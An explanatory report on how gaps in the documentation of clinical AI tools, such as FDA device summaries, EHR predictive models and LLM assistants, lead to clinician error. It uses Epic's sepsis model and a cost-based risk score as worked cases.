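# How incomplete transparency in clinical decision-support AI affects provider error and oversight

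## Decision-support AI and what a clinician may not know about it

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations for prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Simple forms, such as a warning that two drugs interact, follow rules that a pharmacist could write down. Newer forms use artificial intelligence (AI). A developer fits a model to many past cases, and the model produces a score, a mark on an image or a passage of text for the current patient. The clinician often cannot tell how the developer built the model, how well it works on similar patients, or what led to this particular result.

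Haematology laboratories use CellaVision, an AI system, to examine the shape of red blood cells and sort white cells by type. In one English hospital laboratory, it flagged an odd pattern in a patient's red cells that suggested the early signs of a rare anaemia, but it did not show why it had marked those cells as abnormal. Staff had to investigate by hand, and a biomedical scientist there remained unsure how far to trust the flag. It may well have been right, but the scientist could check it only against the cells themselves. *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (Nouis, Uren and Jariwala, 2025) reports the scientist's account, which comes from a study of 40 staff at one trust of the UK's National Health Service (NHS). A single recollection cannot show how often this happens.

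### The tools and the people who handle them

Some AI tools are built into the electronic health record (EHR), the system in which a hospital keeps its notes, test results and orders. Predictive models use these data to estimate the probability of a condition or event, such as sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) or readmission after discharge. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of nonfederal US acute care hospitals had such models in their EHR in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. This figure includes models for billing and missed appointments, but the most common use was predicting inpatients' risks or the course of their illness. Among hospitals with predictive models, 80% used some from their EHR developer, 52% used some from other companies and 50% used some they had built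 themselves. Of hospitals on the market-leading EHR, 90% used predictive models, compared with 50% of hospitals on other EHRs.

Image-reading tools, such as CellaVision, mark, measure or classify what a scan, slide or photograph contains. In stroke care, software searches scans of the brain's blood vessels for blocked large arteries and alerts the treatment team. Zahran, Fuqha and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, describe a trial in four stroke centres in which such software, together with secure messaging, cut the time to the start of clot removal by 11 minutes. Many of these tools count as medical devices, and in the United States their makers need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorisations of AI devices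 up to the end of 2025, from 576 manufacturers. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of the authorisations from 2023 to 2025. The makers range from start-ups to old imaging-equipment firms that add software to the scanners they already sell.

The newest family is large language models (LLMs), which generate text and can answer clinical questions in ordinary language. Zahran and colleagues report that their early uses in neurology include patient education, help with reports and evidence retrieval, and that their risks include invented facts, invented citations and omissions. Clinicians can also open a general-purpose chatbot in a browser, so they may use an LLM during a consultation even if the hospital has not bought or installed one.

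For the other tools, a company or an in-house team usually builds the model, managers buy it, and IT staff connect it to the hospital's systems. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 66% of hospitals with predictive models named a dedicated committee or task force as accountable for evaluating them, 60% named heads of divisions or departments, and 41% named IT staff; most named more than one. The nurse or doctor who sees the score may not have been involved in any of these steps.

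### What the performance figures mean

When developers do publish results, they use a few measures that are easy to confuse. In a hypothetical hospital, 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. A model raises an alert for 135 patients, 40 with sepsis and 95 without.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, is only 40 of 135, or about 30%. If the same model were used at a hospital where 10 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, with the same sensitivity and specificity, it would produce 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones, and the PPV would fall to about 7%.

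Developers most readily quote the AUROC, or AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0.80 means the model ranks 80% of such pairs correctly. The AUROC does not depend on the alert threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing models but much less useful to a clinician, who has to act at one threshold. A clinician interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) said that a model with an AUC of 0.88 is still not a good one if its balance of sensitivity and specificity does not suit the question.

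Calibration is the agreement between a model's predicted probabilities and how often the event occurs. If a model assigns 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should have the event. If only 10 do, the predicted risk is twice the observed rate. The AUROC does not detect this error because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, and doubling every probability leaves the ranking unchanged. Zahran and colleagues found that many of the high-accuracy studies in neurology used a single dataset and did not address calibration.

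### Four kinds of missing information

*Five essential features for adoption of clinical risk prediction tools* reports clinicians' views on a surgical risk calculator. One participant asked to see how the developers had built the calculator and in which populations they had studied it. Another raised the meaning of a required input, the ASA score, which anaesthetists use to grade a patient's general health before surgery. A doctor from another specialty has to look up whether the patient is a two or a three, and two colleagues may then enter different values for the same patient.

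Public documents often lack basic information about AI devices. Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues, in *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*, read the public summaries of 1,016 devices on the FDA's AI list. The summaries gave no detail about the AI for 15.6% of devices, described it only in generic terms for 28.6%, and named a technique such as deep learning for 55.8%. A clinician cannot learn from the name of a technique which patients were in the training data. Fewer than one device in five had a reference to prospective validation, in which researchers test a tool on new patients as they arrive. Missing information can lead to misuse. Mingels and colleagues cite INFLUENCE, a tool that estimates the risk of recurrence in patients who have completed curative treatment for breast cancer. Others applied it to the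 choice of primary treatment.

Even a full account of a model's development does not show a clinician how well it will work on local patients, because of dataset shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. Zahran and colleagues report on a model that detects Parkinson's disease from speech. Its developers worked with 1,306 participants, and the AUROC was 0.889 on a randomly chosen part of that group, but 0.821 and 0.784 on two clinical datasets that were new to the model. The choice of comparison group can matter even more. Models that used smartwatch data separated Parkinson's patients from healthy people with 91.2% balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), but from patients with similar disorders with only 72.4%. Neurologists have to make the second distinction in practice. At the NHS trust that Nouis and colleagues studied,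 a biomedical scientist said that staff double-checked everything after discovering that an AI tool was under-reading certain cell abnormalities in minority populations.

The remedy is local validation, in which a hospital tests the tool on its own patients before or during use. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, a news report on research with 2023 survey data, 61% of US hospitals that used predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had done so for bias. In the 2024 survey by Chang and colleagues, 82% reported some evaluation of accuracy, though these self-reports reveal little about how thorough the evaluations were. Nearly all the rest, 15%, answered that they did not know, even though the survey was addressed to whoever in the hospital knew most about its health IT. A clinician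 in those hospitals would struggle to find anyone who knew whether the tool had been evaluated. If a hospital has not tested a tool, nobody is withholding its local accuracy from clinicians, because that information does not yet exist.

**A clinician may not know why the tool gave an output, or its level of confidence.** The scientist with the blood-cell analyser lacked this information. A flag shown without it looks the same whether the model put the probability of disease at 55% or at 99%, and the two call for different responses. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with 11 radiologists in Thailand who used AI on chest X-rays every day. They did not ask for the whole algorithm. "You don't need to understand deep algorithms, just where the answers come from," said one with 24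 years' experience. Several valued displayed confidence levels and heatmaps, which colour the part of the image that most influenced the result.

A clinician may not know whether a tool uses AI, or which version is running. A coloured score in a patient's record could come from a fixed checklist of vital signs or from a model trained on a million admissions, and the screen may look the same. FDA states that its list of AI devices is not comprehensive, since its staff find devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the summaries or by a device's classification. In a 2025 version of the page, the agency wrote that it would explore ways to tag devices that contain LLMs or other foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Lee and Youn had to count authorisations rather than products, because an updated device can receive a new authorisation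 with its own number. A clinician who finds a published sensitivity for a product therefore also needs to know which version the researchers tested and which one the hospital runs.

### Documentation, explanation and degrees of transparency

Two kinds of information could fill these gaps. Model documentation describes the tool as a whole: its purpose, training data, tested performance, known limits and version. A case-level explanation describes one output: the inputs or image regions that drove it, or the tool's stated reasons. Neither can replace the other. Even with complete documentation for the laboratory's analyser, including sensitivity and specificity for every cell type, the scientist would not have known what was wrong with those particular cells. A heatmap over the cells would have shown where to look, but not how often the analyser is right about rare anaemias. Zahran and colleagues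 state that such displays can show what influenced a prediction but do not prove that the prediction is correct. The distinction also matters legally, because in the United States the status of some CDS software depends partly on whether the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendation.

A clinician may have more or less of both kinds of information. FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of principles drawn up with the agency's Canadian and British counterparts, defines transparency as the degree to which appropriate information about a device is clearly communicated to the relevant audiences. That information includes intended use, development, performance and, "when available", logic, meaning how the device reached its output. Under this definition, a tool whose inner workings nobody can follow may still be fairly transparent if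 its maker describes the training data, the test results and the patients for whom it fails. Disclosure alone does not meet the definition, because the information must also be clear to its audience. Mingels and colleagues showed their interviewees a sample document that reported class imbalance, meaning how unevenly the training data covered different groups of patients. The clinicians thought this item was very important but found the wording too technical to use.

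Transparency is also separate from quality. Zahran and colleagues describe a neural network that searches recordings of the brain's electrical activity for the brief abnormal discharges typical of epilepsy. Tested alongside seven experts, it reached a sensitivity of 82.5% at a specificity of 99% and outperformed a commercial program, although nobody can work out its reasoning from its millions of internal values. The test data came from one centre, and the network made just under 0.2 false detections a minute, or nearly 12 an hour. By contrast, the Cleveland Clinic nomograms are simple charts for predicting the outcome of epilepsy surgery. Researchers developed them on 846 patients and validated them on another 604. Their calibration was acceptable, but their concordance, which is interpreted much like an AUROC, was only 0.60 to 0.61, meaning they ranked about six in ten pairs of patients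 correctly.

Zahran and colleagues nonetheless hold that simple models of this kind may be more informative than complex ones with higher accuracy that have not been tested outside the original data. This is partly right, because a surgeon who knows that a chart is weak can give it little weight. A high accuracy figure from a single dataset does not show how far to trust the model, and it may encourage automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite contrary evidence. But knowing that a chart is weak does not improve its predictions, and an opaque model that had proved accurate in several hospitals would be more useful than a weak chart to a patient deciding about brain surgery.

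## Why the information does not reach the clinician

Information about a clinical AI tool passes from the developer to a regulator or customer, then to hospital staff, and finally to the person treating the patient. Some information is lost along the way, and some was never produced.

### Facts that nobody has

Many image-reading tools use a type of model called a neural network, which turns a scan into numbers and passes them through layers of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers by weights. Training adjusts these weights until the network's outputs are close to the known answers. A large network has millions of weights, and no single weight represents anything a doctor would recognise, such as a blurred margin. The developer can read every weight and still not know why one scan scored 0.8 and the next 0.3. In a simple risk score, each input has its own weight, so anyone can see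 how much a patient's age added to the total. The developer of a neural network has no comparable list of reasons to give the clinician. Heatmaps and similar methods only estimate afterwards which inputs mattered.

Developers could test how well a tool works in women, in older patients or in one ethnic group, but often nobody has. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered clinical trials of every AI device that FDA had authorised by early December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a trial, and nine of those 34 trials had any subgroup analysis. Five broke the results down by sex, four by age, three by race or ethnicity and none by language. Five of the 12 cardiovascular trials excluded pregnant women, although doctors may need the same cardiac tools in an obstetric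 emergency.

The paper's title goes further than its search can support. The team found trials through links in FDA's summary pages, so it would have missed any trial those pages do not mention. Developers also test on stored scans and records without registering a trial. The count is better evidence of what an outsider can find than of all the testing developers have done.

Abulibdeh and colleagues attribute the shortage of testing to financial incentives and regulation. Start-ups depend on short funding cycles, and investors value FDA clearance more than evidence that a device benefits patients. Insurers cover cleared devices with or without such evidence. Most devices also reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. That older product may have had little clinical testing. The explanation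 is consistent with the shortage, but the team did not measure how much each factor contributes.

### What developers keep to themselves

Developers have other information that they do not release. A developer applying to the FDA submits a confidential file and a public summary, and hospitals can look up only the summary. In Europe, even less is often public. Products sold there carry a CE mark, which indicates that they meet EU requirements, but the detailed documents behind the mark are not public. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (2026) therefore had to compare products using vendors' own reports and public material, some of it promotional. It noted that Eudamed, the EU's device register, was still incomplete and had no details on what products do or how their makers validated them. Even a complete register would have gaps, because EU rules require makers to publish the main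 safety and performance data only for certain devices, as *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* (2023) points out.

Companies can protect much of this material as trade secrets, possibly including the training data, the choice of inputs and the weights. A trade secret has commercial value because competitors do not know it, and publication ends the protection. A vendor may also show a hospital its test results under a contract that forbids sharing them. However, clinicians in the United States may speak publicly about their experience with certified health-record software, according to *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) from ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme. This freedom comes from the certification rules, so it may not cover a tool bought separately.

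Companies can also use contracts to get information from AI suppliers. Elation Health, a health-record company, says in its *Decision Support Interventions Regulatory Documentation* that its contracts require outside AI suppliers to document the logic of their models.

Outsiders can count the omissions in published documents, but the documents rarely show why the information is missing, so it is hard to say how often secrecy is the reason. If a public summary has no result for patients over 80, for example, the developer may have withheld the figure, never calculated it, or left it out because nobody required it.

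### What the published documents leave out

Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, downloaded 1,105 FDA summaries of AI devices, published from 2021 to 2025. A program searched them for words such as "bias" and "traceability", and seven researchers then read the passages to see whether they gave evidence or only mentioned the topic. Each summary received a yes or no on each of six principles from an international guideline on trustworthy medical AI.

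Of the 519 summaries the team scored, 57.6% had evidence of robustness, such as a stress test or a check that repeated scans give the same result. A third (33.5%) had evidence of testing across several sites, machines or outside datasets. A quarter (25.0%) had evidence of fairness, such as results for subgroups, and 8.3% had evidence of traceability, meaning records of where the data and model came from or how the maker monitors them. Only 3.5% described any method for explaining outputs. No summary had evidence on all six principles.

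These percentages overstate how many summaries contain evidence, because the team excluded 586 in which it found no relevant evidence. Of all 1,105 summaries, about 12% had evidence on fairness and under 2% had an explanation method. The scoring was also yes-or-no, so a single comparison of men and women counted as much as a thorough analysis. Evidence on fairness rose from 12.8% of scored summaries in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, while evidence on usability, which covers how clinicians work with the device, fell from 36.2% to 16.2%.

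Knowing which facts are missing is more useful to a clinician. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) checked the summaries of 691 devices authorised up to July 2023 against a fixed list of items.

| Item | Devices whose summary lacked it |
|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic make-up of the people studied | 95.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 93.8% |
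| Any data stated to be prospective | 92.3% |
| Performance by subgroup | 91.3% |
| Number of study sites | 81.6% |
| Specificity | 78.0% |
| Sensitivity | 76.0% |
| Sample size | 53.3% |
| Study design | 46.7% |

Lin and colleagues label the first item "demographic characteristics", but all 31 summaries that met it gave the share of participants from ethnic minorities. Age is somewhat easier to find. Salih and colleagues cite a separate review of 692 devices in which about 18% of reports gave ages and 3.6% of validation datasets included a racial or ethnic breakdown.

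A hospital that knows how common the condition is among its own patients can calculate the missing PPV from sensitivity and specificity, but about three-quarters of the summaries lacked sensitivity and specificity too. Some of these omissions are reasonable, because FDA's list includes scanners and image-processing software that make no diagnosis, and sensitivity may not apply to them. The same reason does not excuse the more than half of summaries that omitted the number of people in the study.

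Newer devices are better documented in some respects and worse in others. Lin and colleagues found subgroup results for 2.5% of the devices authorised before 2021 and 19.3% of those authorised later, but the share with results of a safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4%. Their sample covers less than half of the present list, which had reached 1,614 devices by September 2026 (Baser, 2026, *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) audited the 168 devices authorised in 2024. Only 15.5% of their summaries reported race or ethnicity, and less than a fifth gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity. Only 16.7% mentioned a plan, agreed with FDA in advance, for how the maker would update the model, so the buyers of most devices have no public notice of what may change after installation.

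*The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* (Lui and Wang, 2026) proposes that a summary can be full of technical and procedural detail and still give readers few ways to judge whether the device is fair. Nobody has yet tested this hypothesis.

In Europe, *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) covers a smaller sample of 14 CE-marked radiology products in a medium-to-high risk class. The researchers used public information to answer a five-part questionnaire about each product, then converted the answers into a transparency score. The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the maximum. Most products had no public information on how the training data were collected or what population they came from, and four had no published validation results. Fourteen products cannot represent the whole market, but their scores varied widely even though all were sold under the same law.

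Many predictive models inside health records never go through FDA, so the agency has no public summary of them. The main source of information is the record vendor. Epic, which TechTarget credits with 42% of the US acute-care market in 2024, has written "model briefs" for its customers for some years. Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, likened these briefs to a drug's package insert. In March 2021 they collected the briefs for 12 widely adopted models, including those for sepsis and for deterioration on the ward, and checked them against published reporting guidelines. Epic revises the briefs periodically, so a copy that a hospital saved when it bought a model may not describe the model it runs now.

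Since then, US certification rules have required health record vendors to publish how they manage the risks of their predictive tools. *Electronic Health Record Developer Adherence to Federal AI Risk Transparency Requirements*, a preprint, compares the public reports of 35 developers. The reports varied widely in structure and detail and were often incomplete, yet all 35 developers were certified. Elation Health's document, mentioned above, shows how general such a text can be. One passage lists "detailed development logs" and logs of positive and negative outcomes, but does not describe what the logs contain.

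### From the hospital's files to the bedside

When a vendor does supply good documentation, it goes first to managers and IT staff. The US criterion, set out in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), requires record software to let "a limited set of identified users" activate decision-support tools. Healthcare Dive reported that access to the background information is limited in the same way. Those users need not include ward doctors. The information also does not have to appear next to the score. According to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health IT association, the vendor can display it directly, put it behind a further click or link to another page.

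None of the audits above measured how often clinicians open these pages. A trial on a related question suggests that they may seldom do so. *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* (2026) followed 76 people with failing kidney transplants. For half of them, the health record contained a model's estimate of the risk of losing the transplant within a year. Over 12 months, 39% of the patients in that group and 40% in the other reported a conversation about what to do if the transplant failed. User feedback suggested that use of the tool was low and uneven. If doctors often pass over the prediction, they are unlikely to look for a description of the model's training data, though one small, single-centre trial is only weak evidence for this.

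The source of a tool affects how much information the hospital receives about it. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *First Into the Breach* explains that the US documentation rules generally do not extend to third-party tools. Under ONC's rules, a record vendor that offers another company's model as part of its certified product has to document it, but a hospital that buys the same model directly depends on what it can negotiate. This gap is large because many hospitals in the survey by Chang and colleagues used models from other companies or from their own teams. For a model built in-house, the only documentation may be the development team's notes.

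Some information reaches clinicians in a form that is little help. A busy doctor, for example, can do little with the bare fact that a model uses a patient's postcode. In January 2024, FDA scientists wrote that few AI products came with an explanation of how they work that made sense to users, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA defines 'transparency' for AI medical devices*. Clinicians and hospitals then have to work out what the information means for their own patients. *SDOH Data as Health Care Data* (2026) makes this point about the US rules, which let users see whether a model uses data such as race or housing but leave them to judge whether that is a problem.

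### The case for disclosing less

Epic, Amazon and Google opposed the draft US documentation rule, according to *HHS rule goes into effect after pushback from Epic, Amazon* in Becker's Hospital Review. Several arguments support their position, and not all of them cover the same facts.

Intellectual property is a good reason to protect the weights, the training code and the data. A competitor with the weights could run a copy of the model, and a company that has paid specialists to label 100,000 scans has a fair claim to keep them to itself. But the items missing most often from the audited summaries would give a competitor very little. Nobody can rebuild a neural network from the number of test patients, their ages and ethnic groups, or its sensitivity at the chosen threshold. Some items are borderline, such as the full list of inputs or the name of the hospital that supplied the data. According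 to the Bipartisan Policy Center, the US rule already lets developers choose a way of informing customers that avoids sharing the model. The European scores also suggest that secrecy about the rest is largely a choice, since one company can publish ten times as much as another in the same market.

If staff know exactly which entries raise a patient's predicted risk, and a high risk brings a bed or a payment, some may be tempted to game the score by changing the entries. Publishing the test cases would also let a developer train a model on them and report a falsely good result. These concerns justify withholding those details, but not a table of results by age and sex.

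The cost of disclosure depends on whether the developer already has the information. Copying a known sample size into a summary costs almost nothing, whereas a prospective trial or a subgroup test with enough patients in each group can be expensive. Vendors also face different demands from different authorities. Health Tech World's *The need for a risk-based approach to AI and machine learning*, which presents the health record developers' case, warns that a patchwork of state laws would make AI tools harder to build and support. Digital Health Insights reports an official estimate that a US proposal to loosen the certification rules would save $1.53 billion, and 1.4 million hours of developers' time in the first year. That estimate doesn't isolate the cost of documenting AI models. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the proposal would remove 34 of 60 certification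 criteria and revise seven more, and AI model documentation is only part of one of the revised criteria.

Finally, developers can argue that clinicians will not use the detail. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) recounts that the US agency itself has cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility as a reason to drop its documentation requirements. This is the most serious objection, because documentation cannot protect patients if nobody reads it. The objection is weaker for other readers, since a hospital committee choosing between two sepsis models needs the test results even if no ward nurse opens them, and so does a researcher checking the maker's claims. Poor wording is also part of the problem, as with the entry on class imbalance that Mingels and colleagues' interviewees valued but could not use.

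### Large language models

A standard summary of a diagnostic device has entries for the training patients, the intended task and the accuracy on that task, and a general-purpose LLM fits none of them well. Its developer trained it mainly on enormous collections of text, and the companies behind the leading models do not publish a full list of their contents. A doctor cannot find out whether the collections included a withdrawn guideline or the exam questions on which the model scored highly. The model has no single task, so it has no single sensitivity or PPV. It may answer well about drug doses and badly about rare anaemias, and its answers can change with the wording of the question.

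The model can also change without the clinician noticing. A company may replace the version behind a chatbot while keeping the same name and screen, so a model tested in the spring may no longer be in use by the autumn. A hospital that wants to rely on published results needs to know which version was tested, the date of the test, and any instructions that the service adds to the clinician's question.

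When an LLM is built into a health record, information about its training must pass through two companies, the model developer and the record vendor, to reach the doctor. EHRYourWay, a record vendor, offers an optional assistant that suggests diagnoses from what the clinician documents during a visit. Its public description lists the developer as "EHRYourWay (integration); AI model provided by OpenAI" and the model type as a large language model. OpenAI offers many models, so this does not identify the one in use. EHRYourWay can test its own product, but it depends on what OpenAI chooses to release for facts about training. An opinion piece in MedCity News (2024) warned that the opacity of LLMs would make it hard for record vendors to meet the US documentation rules.

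One quantitative comparison of LLM products with older kinds of AI comes from veterinary medicine. *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure* (2026) scored the public documentation of commercial veterinary tools, giving more weight to riskier uses. Imaging tools averaged 13.1% of the maximum score, while generative tools and "ambient" tools, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes, averaged 1.8%. Specific accuracy figures were available from 36.8% of imaging vendors and 2.1% of the others. Veterinary products are subject to different rules and sold to different buyers, so these figures are only a rough guide to human medicine.

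A doctor who uses a general-purpose chatbot on a phone bypasses the purchasing contract, the evaluation committee and the IT department. There are fewer points at which information can get lost, but no colleague has requested test results from the company or tried the model on local cases, and nobody will send a notice when the version changes. The hospital may not know that the doctor used the chatbot.

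## How a model's undisclosed limits become clinical errors

A doctor who answers one sepsis alert learns whether that patient was ill, but not how often such alerts are wrong. Measuring that requires records on thousands of patients, and for many tools nobody outside the company has gathered them. The Epic Sepsis Model is an exception because independent teams have tested it repeatedly since 2021 and Epic has responded publicly. This makes it possible to trace particular errors to facts that clinicians did not have.

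### The first version and the Michigan study

Epic released its sepsis prediction model in 2018. The model is a logistic regression, a formula that weights each input and adds up the results. It gives each inpatient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic's documents and related reports put its AUROC at 0.76 to 0.83. By 2021 the model had 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

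The University of Michigan's health system had a licence for a proprietary sepsis prediction model. Karandeep Singh, a doctor who chaired its machine learning committee, became curious about vendors that disclosed little about how their tools performed. His team's study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these hospitalisations, about 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's threshold, a score of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, giving a sensitivity of 33%. Its specificity was 83% and its PPV was 12%.

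Epic disputed the findings. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company's statement that the researchers had used a "hypothetical" configuration with a low threshold. Epic argued that a low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. But Michigan's own operations committee had chosen the threshold of 6, which was within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have cut the false alerts but could only have added to the missed cases.

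A study of five other hospitals tested higher thresholds. EHRIntelligence reports that at scores of 8 to 10, the model was more specific, but it missed a larger share of true cases and was slower than two older bedside scores, SIRS and SOFA. According to PcMED Project's *How Does a New Sepsis Prediction Model Compare*, patients reached a score of 8 a median of 68 minutes after the study's time zero for sepsis, but met the SIRS criteria, which use signs such as temperature and pulse, after 7 minutes.

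Epic also pointed to 183 patients in the Michigan study whom the model would probably have caught and clinicians might otherwise have missed. Of the 843 septic patients the model flagged, 660 received antibiotics in time anyway and 183 did not. Wong and colleagues presented this as a poor yield because those 183 patients made up 7% of all sepsis cases. The model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations in total, so staff would have had to check about 38 patients for each of the 183. A hospital might accept that workload, but a study of past records cannot show that an alert would have led to earlier antibiotics.

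Epic replied that administrators could see the full formula and inputs, and that customers could find accuracy figures and training information on its website for users. This is a fair answer to the charge that Epic hid the model. But nobody could have determined the model's positive predictive value (PPV) at Michigan from the formula, and the accuracy range Epic supplied did not hold there.

### What the figures mean on a ward

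Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients and 70 of them (7%) have or develop sepsis. With a sensitivity of 33%, the model flags 23 of the 70 and misses 47. With a specificity of 83%, it also flags 17% of the 930 other patients, or 158. Staff receive 181 alerts, of which 23 are correct, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is nearly 13%. The Michigan PPV was slightly lower because sepsis occurred in 6.6% of hospitalisations there, which this example rounds to 7%.

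The 819 patients without an alert include the 47 missed cases, so their risk is 5.7%. An alert therefore raises a patient's estimated risk from 7% to 13%, while the absence of one lowers it only to about 6%. The study's negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who did not have sepsis, was 95%. This offers little reassurance because 93% of all patients did not have sepsis.

A doctor who knew this would keep ordering tests whenever a patient looked ill, even without an alert. After an alert, the same doctor would check the patient quickly, since seven times out of eight there is no sepsis to treat. Managers could use the figures to estimate workload. If each check takes ten minutes, responding to 181 alerts takes about 30 hours of staff time and finds 23 cases, some of which the staff already know about. Repeating the check at every high score takes far more work per case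 found. Healthcare Innovation reports that clinicians who re-examined patients each time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, would examine 109 patients to find one. Doctors and managers can't make these decisions from an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

Clinicians can learn a model's undisclosed limits from experience, but only slowly. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, observes that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and so cannot judge a model across a population. A nurse who answers ten alerts should expect about one true case if the positive predictive value is 13% and two or three if it is 25%, and chance can easily hide that difference. Missed cases are even harder to notice because they produce no alert.

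### A label that stands for something else

Each training case has a label, which is the known answer. For the first version of its model, Epic labelled patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh explains in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that this is a problem because hospitals bill differently and clinicians miss sepsis. If nobody recognised a patient's sepsis, the training data could count that patient as not having it, and the model would learn to give low scores to similar patients, for whom a doctor most needs a warning.

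Singh and Epic disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts, but Singh did not accuse Epic of a miscalculation. Epic's AUROC could be correct under its own definition and still mislead ward clinicians who saw only the words "sepsis risk".

The clearest case of a misleading label comes from the commercial risk scores that many US health systems use to allocate limited places in programmes for patients with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such algorithm, which used the future cost of a patient's care as its label. Cost partly reflects illness, since sick people need expensive treatment, but it also reflects access to care. Black patients had less access, so the system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients.

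The data covered 49,618 primary care patients at one academic hospital. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor could easily read the risk score as a measure of need, and the resulting error was to leave out patients whose illness had not yet cost much.

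Ordinary accuracy testing would not have exposed the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the classifiers predicted costs equally well for both groups, so the fault lay entirely in the choice of what to predict. If one line in the documentation had stated that the score estimates spending, a doctor could have referred a patient with several uncontrolled conditions despite the patient's low score.

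### Inputs that record what clinicians already suspect

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures, a lactate test or antibiotics. These orders enter the health record, and a model that uses them as inputs will then raise the patient's sepsis score. Researchers call this label leakage. The score may be accurate, but the doctor already suspected sepsis.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the first Epic model's accuracy came from this source. The study calculated that accuracy three times for 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, each time discarding later scores.

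| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any order that suggested suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last AUROC is slightly worse than chance. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one such order before the patient met the criteria, so the model could rarely have alerted them before they acted. Some of the fall may instead be due to the record containing less information early in a stay, but a ward still needs its early warning system to work at that stage.

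A doctor might order blood cultures on a hunch, see the score rise an hour later and take the rise as a second opinion, when the order itself may have caused part of it. Without a list of the model's inputs, the doctor may count the same evidence twice and treat for sepsis with more confidence than the patient's condition justifies. The leak can also make a model look better to buyers, because an evaluation that includes the late scores produces the results in the first row of the table.

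### The revised model

Epic began work on a second version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared, and released it in 2022. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it had switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that did not exist when the company developed the first model (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). Documents obtained by STAT, a health news outlet, showed that the new model relied less on antibiotic orders and that Epic now recommended that each hospital train it on local data before use (*Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*).

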